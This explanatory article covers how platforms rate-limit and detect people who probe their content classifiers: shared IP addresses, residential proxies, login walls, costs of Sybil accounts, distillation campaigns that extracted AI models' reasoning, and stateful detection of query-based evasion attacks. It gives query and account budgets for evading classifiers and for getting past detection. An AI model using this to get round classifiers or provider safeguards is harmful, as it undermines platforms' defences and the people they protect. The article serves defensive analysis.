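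Facebook has also made the addresses of posts harder to guess and reuse. Every post, picture and profile has an identifier, which used to appear in its web address. Scrapers guessed these identifiers or bought lists of them, and used them to combine data from different sources. In 2022, Facebook began replacing the identifiers in web addresses with ones that combine the original with a timestamp and change over time, as Burriesci explained in *Deterring Scraping By Protecting Facebook Identifiers*. Links already shared are meant to keep working.

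Rotating identifiers don't hinder a prober who checks their own uploads, because the prober can find those in their own profile. They may do more to hinder someone who tries to learn about a classifier without uploading anything, by collecting other people's posts and checking later which ones have disappeared. This method takes many repeated reads, which Meta's data limits are also designed to prevent. It is a poor way to prepare an evasion attack, because the observer can't choose the posts and so can't test small variations of one picture near the decision boundary.

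## What changes when the visitor is logged out?

Platforms know much more about logged-in visitors than logged-out ones. An account has an age, a history of posts and violations, and contacts whose accounts the platform can also examine. Its owner usually has something to lose if the platform suspends it. A logged-out visitor has only a network address, a device fingerprint and perhaps a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser to recognise it later. The visitor can delete the cookie in seconds and change the fingerprint with a little more effort, so limits on logged-out traffic depend mostly on the address.

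NetSPI, a security-testing company, built a fake message board that allows 10,000 requests a day, with lower limits per minute and per hour. Visitors who exceed a limit get a strike, and three strikes lead to a block. Strikes count against the visitor's account, or against their IP address if they are logged out. NetSPI calls the IP address rule unrealistic, mainly because it could block everyone at a university or on a public Wi-Fi network.

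A limit on requests per address can be too strict for people who share an address and too loose for someone who has many. If 1,000 people share one address, a limit of 10,000 requests a day leaves 10 for each person. Under the same limit, someone with 51,000 addresses could make 510 million requests a day.

### Many people behind one address

The older internet protocol, IPv4, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and the organisations that hand them out had used up their reserves by the early 2010s. Many internet providers therefore make hundreds or thousands of subscribers share one address. The subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

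In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) searched for IP addresses shared by many users in the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that delivers web pages from servers close to visitors. They counted each address's requests per hour over three weekdays in July 2025. One household's requests vary erratically, whereas the combined requests of many households rise and fall smoothly with the time of day. They classed an address as massively shared if its strongest rhythm was 24 hours long and the sum of three regular waves explained more than 70% of the variation in its traffic. When they added up the traffic of US subscribers who each had their own address, the total consistently passed this test once it included about 75 subscribers.

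Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses were classed as shared, but they sent 41.1% of the IPv4 traffic. On average, a shared address sent about 43 times as much traffic as an unshared one, so a limit based on an ordinary household would block it almost immediately. Shared addresses sent 29% of the traffic in Europe, 32% in North America, more than half in Asia and Africa, and 97% in Somalia.

The 41.1% share of traffic is more reliable than the 1.6% share of addresses. In two large blocks where each subscriber has a separate address, the method still classed up to 2% of addresses as shared. Some of these may belong to offices or public Wi-Fi networks, but if the rest are mistakes, similar mistakes could make up much of the 1.6%. They would hardly affect the 41.1%, which comes mainly from very busy addresses.

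Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare found in *One IP address, many users* that the company's customers rate-limited IP addresses shared by a carrier's users three times as often as other addresses. Bots made an average of 7% of requests from the shared addresses and 13.1% from the rest. The number of people behind an address, rather than automation, probably triggered the limits.

A platform can set a higher query limit for addresses that it knows many people share. Cloudflare trained a classifier to distinguish carrier-shared addresses, VPNs and proxies, and single-subscriber addresses, and it was right 98% of the time on its test data. But a higher limit also gives more queries to a prober who uses the same mobile carrier.

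The newer protocol, IPv6, has enough addresses to give every household its own block, and Hsu and colleagues found that only 5.6% of IPv6 traffic came from massively shared blocks. A platform could therefore limit each block separately without affecting many bystanders. This doesn't yet help much in Africa, where sharing is most common, because less than a fifth of the traffic from shared IPv4 addresses there came from networks that also had IPv6.

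### Many addresses behind one person

A residential proxy service sends its customers' traffic through other people's home connections. Requests reach the website from the address of an ordinary household, whose members may be visiting the same site. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, lists off-brand picture frames, streaming boxes, phone apps, browser extensions and pirated games among the products that route this traffic through a home connection. Some owners agree to this, at least formally. Bright Data, one of the largest providers, offers app makers code that lets users choose between seeing adverts, paying, and sharing idle bandwidth.

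*Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, describes a single bot that reached CrowdSec's customers from 51,000 home addresses. With that many addresses, a prober could send HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries without using any address twice. Even if a logged-out service accepted only one query per address per day, the 100,000 queries of the original Boundary Attack would take two days. Blocking neighbouring addresses wouldn't help, because the homes are scattered over many providers.

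Estimates of the size of these networks vary, and Google (2026) calls it extremely hard to estimate. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* that the Digital Citizens Alliance, a US advocacy group, counted 20 million US connections used by proxy services.

Network operators can find exits more directly than websites can. *Exit Signs* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026) took apart the exit software of 17 providers and identified 3,900 addresses of the servers that pass customers' traffic to the exits. It then searched a national research and education network's traffic for connections to those servers, and found exits at about 80% of the connected institutions, mostly on what appeared to be personal devices on campuses. Some of the exit software had come bundled with other software or spread through synchronised browser profiles. A social platform can't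 use this method, because it sees only the traffic between the exit and itself. At a university, thousands of students and a proxy customer may also share the same address.

Governments and technology companies have started to act against the proxy networks. In January 2026 Google disrupted IPIDEA, which more than 550 threat groups had used, according to TechRadar. On 2 July the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a rival owned by the publicly traded Israeli company Alarum Technologies, according to Krebs's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). Google estimated that NetNut had at least 2 million devices and had seen 316 threat groups using suspected NetNut exits in one week in June. Alarum had disputed that NetNut was a botnet.

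Device makers can also cut off the supply of residential proxies. Gold (2026) reports in *Residential Proxies Are a National Security Threat* that LG moved to ban proxy apps from its TVs after researchers found that over 42% of its apps could covertly turn a TV into a proxy. Gold, who helped launch the social network Bluesky, considers US residential proxies the major source of spam and manipulation on social media.

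It's unclear how long the disruption will last. Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks proxies, expected a big impact because many customers had moved to NetNut after the action against IPIDEA. Google says it reduced NetNut's pool by millions of devices, but warns that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it, as IPIDEA did. CrowdSec published its account of the 51,000 addresses five months after the NetNut seizure, so home IP addresses are still available in bulk.

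Blocking every known exit would also cut off honest people, including the household whose connection the proxy customer uses. Users of Browser Use and Skyvern, the two cloud-based AI agents that Fayolle and colleagues saw using household connections, would lose access too. Both openly advertise their US residential proxies.

### Four combinations of login and action

Whether a visitor has logged in affects reading and writing differently.

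| Combination | Typical action | Limit counts against | Main signal | Usual response | What a prober could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out read | Opening a public post from a link | Address, cookie, device | Many pages from one address | Login prompt, CAPTCHA or refusal | Whether a post is visible to strangers |
| Logged-in read | Scrolling, searching | Account | Far more profiles or posts than people normally view | Temporary reading limit | What happened to their own uploads |
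| Logged-out write | Signing up, logging in, trying a demonstration | Address, device, email address or phone number | Many attempts from one source | CAPTCHA, phone check or refusal | Which sign-ups pass, or a demonstration's score |
| Logged-in write | Posting a picture | Account | Speed, near-copies, earlier violations | Lower limit, removal or suspension | Whether the content classifier accepts a chosen input |

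Logged-in writes are the most useful queries for evading a content classifier because the prober chooses the input. They are also the easiest for a platform to punish.

### Signing up and logging in

Sign-up and login are the main write requests a social platform has to accept from logged-out visitors. Before creating an account, the platform may run a separate classifier on the visitor's IP address, device, email address or phone number, and how quickly they filled in the form. A prober can change one of these at a time and see which registrations pass.

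Probing the sign-up classifier may take few queries. For example, if the platform refuses all email addresses from a certain provider, two or three attempts can reveal the rule. The prober also has no account to lose. The main expense is the inputs, because a new phone number costs money, unlike changing a pixel to probe an image classifier.

The platform can make the result less informative by accepting a doubtful registration and checking the account later, with a system such as Facebook's Deep Entity Classification. A prober who recorded every new account as a success would then learn the wrong boundary. But the account can post in the meantime.

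Forms can also reveal facts unrelated to the classifier. In the first part of its guide, NetSPI describes a sign-up form that returned the message "phone number taken", so anyone could find out which numbers had accounts. The password-reset form returned the account holder's email address. NetSPI recommends showing the same message whether or not the account exists. This makes the forms slightly less helpful to people who have forgotten which address they registered with.

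When a logged-out visitor tries to log in, the platform can count failed attempts against the account they are trying to enter. Someone who guesses that account's password from a thousand home IP addresses then still faces one limit. But if the platform locked the account after ten failures, anyone could lock out the owner by failing on purpose. The platform can avoid this by asking for a code sent to the owner's phone instead of locking the account.

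### Demonstration services

Some companies let anyone try their classifier on a web page without an account. This can be a prober's best option, because the page returns an answer immediately, often with a score, and submitting something forbidden carries no penalty.

Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is, had a public demonstration page. In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington used it to show that small misspellings could greatly lower the score of an insulting sentence. If a platform filters comments with the same model, a prober can do most of the testing on the demonstration page and post only the finished text. The platform's rate limits and penalties would not apply to those test queries.

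The company can require an account, return only a label or a rounded score, or limit each IP address to a few tries, though that limit is weak against bots that use residential proxies. The company can also run a different model on the page, but attacks developed against that model may still work on the real classifier.

### Login walls

A platform can avoid much of the trouble with addresses by requiring an account even for reading. NetSPI lists this first among its five principles against scraping. This requirement works only if accounts are hard to get. Anyone could register on NetSPI's message board without checks, so even after the company added rate limits, a scraper could have copied all 500,000 fake profiles within minutes.

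On 30 June 2023, Twitter, now X, stopped showing posts to logged-out visitors. The next day its owner, Elon Musk, announced temporary limits on how many posts an account could read per day, citing extreme levels of data scraping and system manipulation. He raised the limits twice within hours.

| Type of account | First limit | Second limit | Third limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
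| Unverified | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| New and unverified | 300 | 400 | 500 |

Twitter set the lowest limits for the accounts that were easiest to replace. Under its third set of limits, reading a million posts a day took 100 verified accounts, 1,000 older unverified ones or 2,000 new ones. The verified accounts would have cost $800 a month at the usual $8 each, so a company that wanted the data could easily have afforded it unless Twitter suspended the accounts.

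The limits also affected ordinary users. An unverified user who spent five seconds on each post would have reached the first limit after 50 minutes. Twitter said the limits affected only a small percentage of users, and that it had given no warning because bad actors would have changed their behaviour. Within days it let logged-out visitors open individual posts again, but search still required an account. Threads, Meta's competitor launched that week, tightened its rate limits before the end of the month because of spam attacks.

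A login wall adds little protection against probing by upload, because the prober needs an account for that anyway, but it does make the results harder to check. Without one, a prober who suspects that the platform is hiding a post from everyone else can check by opening it in a logged-out browser. With a login wall, the prober needs a second account, which the platform may connect to the first.

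The major platforms now combine public profiles with tight control over programs. Casoria and Romano compared five of them in 2026:

| Platform | Default visibility of an account | Official access for programs |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Friends | Reviewed apps, with users' consent |
| Instagram | Public | Business and creator accounts only |
| LinkedIn | Public, with more detail for closer connections | The user's own profile; other uses need approval |
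| X | Public | Paid plans |
| TikTok | Public, except for under-16s | Vetted academics in the US and Europe; no raw public data for businesses |

Some public information can only be read by logged-in visitors. Casoria and Romano studied only information that their participants had made public on Facebook and LinkedIn, but the platforms' controls still required them to collect it through logged-in sessions. Bluesky is more open, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), because researchers can get its data through an open interface without applying for access.

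### Court rulings on logged-out collection

A login wall also strengthens the platform's legal position, because people agree to its terms when they open an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Meta sued a proxy provider for collecting and selling data from Facebook and Instagram. A federal judge in California rejected Meta's claim for breach of contract in January 2024. He interpreted Meta's terms as governing what people do as users of its services, so they did not prohibit anyone from collecting public data while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had collected data from behind the login, and it dropped the rest of the case the following month.

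Casoria and Romano cite this ruling and two others as holding that collecting public data while logged out doesn't breach a platform's terms, but the other two had different grounds. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court found that collecting public profiles probably didn't violate the federal law against computer hacking. A lower court later ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In *X v. Bright Data* (May 2024), the judge dismissed X's complaint mainly because its claims about copying public posts conflicted with federal copyright law. X's users own their posts, and X couldn't use contract law to create its own version of copyright.

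These rulings give a prober little protection, because uploading test pictures requires an account and therefore agreement to the terms. Meta has also sued people who collected data through accounts. Romero's *Taking Action Against Scraping for Hire* describes two cases from 2022. One was against Octopus, a company whose customers handed over their login details so that its software could collect data from their accounts. The other was against a man who used automated Instagram accounts to copy more than 350,000 profiles. Meta had already disabled accounts of his, sent him a formal demand to stop, and revoked his access.

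Platforms have also made legal claims that don't depend on their terms of service. Meta accused Octopus of violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted works. In late 2025, Reddit and Google each sued SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results, under the same law. If courts accept that a CAPTCHA or rate limit is such a barrier, bypassing one could be illegal even for logged-out visitors.

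### Researchers outside the wall

Login walls also keep out people with good reasons to view posts. Web archives can't preserve posts their programs can't open, and citizens without an account can't read a public authority's posts. Outside auditors face a particular problem because studying a classifier's mistakes can look like probing it. The team that tested 15,296 terms on YouTube sent more queries than many evasion attacks need.

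Platforms and lawmakers have responded with vetted access, in which researchers identify themselves and explain what they need. A platform can then limit a known person instead of an IP address. The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with more than 45 million EU users to offer this access. The requirement covers about 25 platforms, according to Bruns in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

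Under Article 40 of the Act, qualified researchers have been able to ask platforms directly for publicly accessible data since 2023. For non-public data, they apply through a portal that opened in October 2025. A national regulator checks their independence, funding and data protection plans before sending the request to the platform. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) gives late February 2026 as the expected date of the first decisions.

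Access to public data has been disappointing so far. Researchers report unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), and those granted access may receive less data than ordinary users can see. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that access to non-public data could have the same problem, because researchers must specify what they need without knowing what the platform holds. The Commission has begun to enforce the rules, and in December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

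Even if Article 40 worked smoothly, it would be an imperfect substitute for testing a classifier. Data on past decisions can reveal things a prober would never find, such as how often a platform wrongly removes posts in a particular language. But the YouTube team learned the most from changing single words in otherwise identical titles, and Article 40 does not give researchers permission to run such tests on the live system. The team would probably not have qualified for non-public data anyway, because applicants must belong to a research organisation.

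A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request if sharing the data would create a serious security weakness or expose trade secrets. This objection is partly legitimate for a spam or nudity classifier, since a detailed list of the classifier's mistakes would help people evade it. But a platform could also use this objection to hide an unreliable classifier.

The Act also requires platforms to carry out yearly risk assessments and pay for audits by outside firms. The resulting reports are so long and legalistic that *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces an AI tool for searching them.

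A platform could give auditors what the data requests don't by opening a separate test channel, where approved researchers would submit thousands of inputs to the current classifier from named accounts. The platform wouldn't publish the inputs or issue strikes for them, and it could log every query and withhold exact scores. Researchers would have to trust that the channel used the same classifier as the live platform, but they could check this by posting a small sample through ordinary accounts.

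## What happens when the queries are spread over many accounts?

A limit on each account only restrains a prober who can't easily get more accounts. Security researchers call accounts Sybil accounts when one actor runs many of them while pretending to be many people, and each account has its own allowance. If the platform cuts the limit from 50 uploads a day to 5, the prober needs ten times as many accounts to keep the same speed, but the lower limit also applies to honest users.

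### What the attacker pays

The strength of a limit per account depends on what accounts cost. The attacker's total cost is roughly

cost = k × p + N + L,

where k is the number of accounts needed, p is the price of each, N is the cost of network connections and L is the cost of labour. The platform's rules determine k. Someone who wants to finish the 1,752 queries of a typical HopSkipJump attack in one day needs 36 accounts under a limit of 50 uploads a day. If each account is useful only until its seventh flagged upload, the same attack needs 137 accounts, so the penalties matter more than the rate limit.

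Suppose, for illustration, that each phone-verified account costs $0.50, the network connections cost $20 and the labour costs $150. An attack using 137 accounts then costs 137 × $0.50 + $20 + $150 = $238.50, and accounts make up less than a third of the total. If the platform makes accounts ten times as expensive, the total rises to $855, or 3.6 times as much. But most of the labour goes into writing software that the attacker can reuse. Leaving labour out, each further attack costs $88.50 with the cheaper accounts and $705 with the more expensive ones. Expensive accounts are therefore a bigger obstacle to someone who probes regularly than to someone who does it once.

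### Costlier sign-up and lower limits for newcomers

A platform can raise p by asking new users for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. The market for access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shows how attackers respond. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and its barriers include phone verification, credit card requirements and live biometric checks. According to Zilan Qian's profile of the grey market, summarised in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), dealers register or buy accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and produce fake identity documents. If these methods fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the checks in person.

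Each barrier raises the dealers' costs, but their customers still pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Dealers save money by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several users and selling logs of their customers' conversations. Some cheat by passing requests to a cheaper model. Students, programmers and hobbyists therefore pay for much of the infrastructure that a large-scale attacker can use. If the attacker shares accounts with paying customers, p may be much lower than the cost of creating an account would suggest.

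Lower limits for new accounts raise k instead. If new accounts could upload only 5 pictures a day, an attacker would need 351 accounts to finish HopSkipJump's queries in one day. Few honest newcomers would notice the limit. An attacker can get around it by waiting until the accounts are older, which delays the attack, or by buying old accounts, which are likely to cost more.

The platform can also treat connected accounts as one. For example, if 20 accounts share a payment card, the platform can add up their flagged uploads and suspend all 20 after seven flags in total. The 20 accounts are then no more useful to a prober than one, so the prober has to buy 20 times as many accounts or pay for a separate card for each.

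| Rule | Accounts for one HopSkipJump attack in a day | At $0.50 each | At $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 uploads a day | 36 | $18 | $180 |
| 5 uploads a day | 351 | $175.50 | $1,755 |
| Seven flags per account | 137 | $68.50 | $685 |
| Seven flags per group of 20 linked accounts | 2,740 | $1,370 | $13,700 |

A platform can link accounts through payment cards, similar timing, or the shared devices and addresses that Facebook's Deep Entity Classification considers. These links can also connect honest people, such as a family who share a card and a tablet. Following chains of links is riskier still, because a student who borrows a friend's laptop may end up in the same group as everyone the friend has shared a device with. The platform can reduce this risk by requiring several kinds of link before it acts.

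### Clustering accounts by what they do

Accounts can be connected even if they share no card or device. SynchroTrap, a system from 2014 that Facebook has used, looks for groups of accounts that keep doing the same things at about the same times. In outline, this kind of clustering has four steps:

1. The platform records each action as an account, a time and a target, such as the post that the account liked.
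2. It compares pairs of accounts and counts their matching actions, meaning those with the same target within, say, ten minutes of each other.
3. It links two accounts if their similarity exceeds a threshold over a long enough period.
4. It collects linked accounts into clusters and investigates the large ones.

A common measure of similarity is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions the two accounts took between them. If one account took 40 actions, another took 50, and 30 of them match, the similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. Two strangers may both like a post about a goal in the same minute, but they are unlikely to match on half of their actions over several weeks.

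Comparing every pair of accounts takes a lot of computation, because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. A platform can avoid most of this work by comparing only accounts that share at least one target.

This method suits attacks in which many accounts have to act on the same thing, such as liking one post. A prober's accounts don't need a common target. They upload different versions of a picture, and in an evasion attack they mostly take turns, since each query depends on earlier answers. The platform would have to link them through their cards, devices or networks, or through the similarity of their pictures. Comparing pictures requires a store of past queries from all accounts.

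### Seventy days against the collusion networks

The most detailed public test of these measures concerned fake likes on Facebook. *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* describes websites that automatically use each member's account to like other members' posts. Members make this possible by giving the website an access token, a string of characters that Facebook issues when a user allows another company's app to act for them. The websites' operators earn money from advertisements and premium plans.

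A collusion network pays almost nothing per account, because real people give it access to theirs in return for likes. These accounts are also hard to recognise, since their owners otherwise use them normally.

The researchers created 22 Facebook accounts and joined a different network with each. Between November 2015 and February 2016 they requested likes for more than 11,000 posts and received over 2.7 million, from 1,008,021 different accounts. The largest network, hublaa.me, had at least 295,000 members. Many of the networks used CAPTCHAs to prevent automation, which the researchers passed with a paid solving service. Two networks accepted only ten requests a day from each account. The researchers could not count the full membership of those two because they had only one account in each.

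From August to October 2016 the researchers and Facebook tried one countermeasure after another, while the test accounts kept requesting likes. The paper gives detailed results for two networks:

| Measure | official-liker.net | hublaa.me |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per token cut more than tenfold | From over 400 likes per post to under 200, then recovery after about a week | No effect |
| Half of the identified tokens cancelled | From 350 to 275, then gradual recovery | From 320 to 250, then gradual recovery |
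| All identified tokens cancelled, then half of new ones daily | Settled at about 100 | Sharp fall, then partial recovery |
| All newly identified tokens cancelled daily | Between 110 and 192 | Steady fall, site closed for six days, then 120 |
| Clustering with SynchroTrap | No major effect | No major effect |
| Daily and weekly limits per IP address | Stopped at once | No lasting effect |
| Likes from two hosting networks blocked | Already stopped | Stopped |

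The stricter limit on tokens failed because the networks had so many tokens. If hublaa.me picked 320 of its 295,000 members at random for each post, each member would be picked about once every 920 posts. Facebook did not reduce the limit further because a lower limit might have affected honest users.

Cancelling tokens worked better but never stopped the networks completely. The researchers could cancel only the tokens they saw the networks use on test accounts, and new and returning members kept supplying others. A platform that suspends probing accounts one at a time has the same problem if the prober can replace them as quickly.

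SynchroTrap failed because the accounts rarely acted together. About 76% of the hublaa.me accounts that liked the researchers' posts did so only once. If the network picked accounts at random, two members who had each given 1,000 likes through it would have about one in common, a similarity of about 0.05%. The networks also spread each account's likes over time, with the test accounts giving an average of only 5 to 10 an hour.

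The limits per IP address worked because the networks had far fewer addresses than accounts. A few addresses sent most of official-liker.net's likes. The limits stopped that network and the other popular ones except hublaa.me, which had more than 6,000 addresses. All of these belonged to two hosting companies that tolerate abuse, so on day 70 Facebook blocked likes sent through the vulnerable apps from either company's network.

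Facebook could make these limits strict because they applied only to likes that other companies' software sent with access tokens. People who used Facebook in an ordinary browser were unaffected, even if they shared an IP address. Suspending the exploited apps would have been simpler, but one of them, HTC Sense, had about a million daily users. The researchers received no complaints from popular app developers, and the measures were still working more than six months later.

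The same address limits would probably be less effective today. The researchers expected that the networks might switch to botnets and proxies, and residential proxy services now offer millions of home IP addresses. They proposed using test accounts to find the new addresses, which works against a service that lets anyone join, but a prober who works alone has no reason to let anyone in. The platform could still buy accounts from the dealers who supply probers and look for features that those accounts share.

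### Distillation campaigns against AI companies

The largest recent campaigns with Sybil accounts have targeted AI models for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but some also collect answers from competitors' models without permission. Although these campaigns aim to copy a model's abilities rather than probe a filter, they resemble the extraction of a classifier and show how widely an attacker can spread a large number of queries.

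In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Uren, Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

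In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a third campaign, whose operators tried to extract the model's "protected reasoning", the internal record of how it works through a task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when the company fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

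| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or prompts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported by Anthropic in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, according to Anthropic | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July 2026 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

The second campaign lasted 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a person can easily reach in one conversation. In the third, each user sent about four prompts over two days. Any per-account limit that paying customers would accept would be too loose to stop either campaign. Usage varied widely between accounts, though. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges with only hundreds of accounts, or thousands per account.

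The second campaign sent 640,000 queries a day, enough for 365 HopSkipJump attacks. On a social platform, the attacker would have lost many of the accounts because of flagged uploads. A request for help with data analysis breaks no content rule, so a distiller faces no such penalty until the company recognises the pattern.

Anthropic detected distillation spread over many accounts by comparing the accounts with each other. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot's were harder to connect because they were of several types and reached Claude by different routes. In some cases, variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Resellers make such patterns harder to detect by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts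 at once, and its operators replaced those that Anthropic banned.

Large business customers can produce some of these patterns too, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), so high volume alone is not evidence of abuse. The attributions are also less certain than the numbers of accounts. The article reports that in September the three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and that China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts in its case to Moonshot but published no technical evidence, and it was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

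According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the agencies advised AI companies to improve their detection of unusual accounts and networks, share more information, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Distillers may notice the altered answers, because the agencies had already seen some of them test whether a provider had changed its model's behaviour.

### What reduced the harvest by 90 to 99%

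In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that this figure measures the reasoning text that distillers extracted, and credits the fall to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. The figure therefore does not show that the same share of fraudulent accounts had gone.

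*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 (Xu Chao) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the defences in more detail. Some restrict what an account can obtain. For two recent models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the record of Claude's earlier conversation, which blocks one way of extracting the reasoning. Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning. A two-stage classifier also blocks attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

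Other measures target the accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It also lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September, it resumed charging for requests that the safeguards block, so attackers now pay for failed attempts.

Account measures probably caused the smaller part of the fall. Anthropic was already banning accounts in February, when dealers simply replaced them. Restricting the reasoning makes every account less valuable, including those Anthropic hasn't found. OpenAI also combined the two approaches by banning accounts, tightening sign-up and fixing the flaw that had exposed the reasoning.

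Distillers can still collect ordinary answers and summaries. In a test reported by Xu Chao, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. A 99% fall in extracted reasoning would therefore reduce the benefit of distillation by less than 99%.

The ban on editing earlier conversation forces some legitimate developers to update their software. The classifier also occasionally blocks honest requests, and developers still pay for those. If the false-alarm rate applies to each request, a developer who sends a million could have up to 1,000 blocked. Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) of paid traffic and described the lost revenue as meaningful. It argues that other companies need similar defences because distillers will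 otherwise switch to less protected models.

### Cost per record and cost per evasion

In 2026, Malya Jain, an engineer at Meta, proposed judging defences by the attacker's cost per record, such as one copied profile. The number of banned accounts doesn't show whether a defence works, because the attacker may have replaced them all.

The Vienna researchers' lookups on WhatsApp show how much a limit per account can change this number. At the illustrative price of $0.50 per account, their five accounts would have cost $2.50, or less than a tenth of a cent per million of the 3.5 billion users they found. With a lifetime limit of 10,000 numbers per account, they would have needed 6.3 million accounts, which would have cost $3.15 million, or $900 per million users.

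For probing, the cost per successful evasion is a better measure than the cost per label, which is the nearest equivalent to the cost per record. It is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A scraper who is stopped halfway keeps half of the profiles, but a prober who is stopped halfway through an evasion attack may have hundreds of labels and still no picture that gets past the classifier.

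This measure also changes when attacks improve, even if the platform's defences and the price of accounts stay the same. In the tests on CLIP by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, the basic attack succeeded on 16.2% of pictures after 2,000 queries, and on 48.7% when it used initial guesses from other models. If half the queries were flagged and each account lasted for seven flags, an attempt would take 143 accounts. At $0.50 per account, plus $20 in total for network connections, the attempt would cost $91.50. A successful evasion would then cost about $565 with the basic attack and $188 with the improved one.

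For extraction, the platform could use the cost of making a copy that agrees with the original on, say, 95% of test inputs. In both cases it matters how long the result stays useful. A $565 evasion is expensive if it works for one picture until the next retraining, but cheap if a spammer can reuse it in a million messages. A platform could measure these costs by giving hired testers a budget, letting them buy accounts on the open market, and recording how much they spend before they succeed.

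## Can the queries themselves give a slow prober away?

A prober who waits between uploads and uses many accounts can stay below every rate limit, but the pictures in an evasion attack still resemble one another. Stateful detection finds this resemblance by comparing each new query with earlier ones, whereas an ordinary classifier processes each query separately. This comparison can work even if the queries arrive days apart, as long as the platform has kept the earlier ones.

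Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the parts that most of these systems share. They work roughly as follows:

1. A feature extractor condenses the new picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers.
2. The system measures the distance between these numbers and those of each picture in its query store.
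3. If the distance to any stored picture is below a threshold, the system raises an alarm.
4. The platform acts on the alarm, for example by rejecting the query or suspending the account.
5. The system adds the new picture's numbers to the store.

Suppose the feature extractor produces two numbers per picture, the threshold is 0.05, and the store contains (0.20, 0.70), (0.90, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.40). A new picture at (0.21, 0.69) is 0.014 away from the first stored picture, so it raises an alarm. One at (0.60, 0.80) is at least 0.41 away from all three, so it passes. The calculation does not use the time between uploads.

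### One store per account

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing each account's queries separately. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to pictures that look alike, including slightly rotated or brightened copies. The system then calculates the average distance from a new picture to the 50 most similar pictures the account has sent. If the average is too small, the platform cancels the account.

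Averaging over 50 pictures allows a more sensitive threshold without more false alarms, but it prevents the system from reacting before an account's 51st query. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, submitted in random order, would raise an alarm. They note that a real service might need a lower rate.

The system's test used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The original Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 alarms, or one every 51 queries. The system caught the attack almost as early as it could, and an attacker would have lost 288 accounts attacking one picture.

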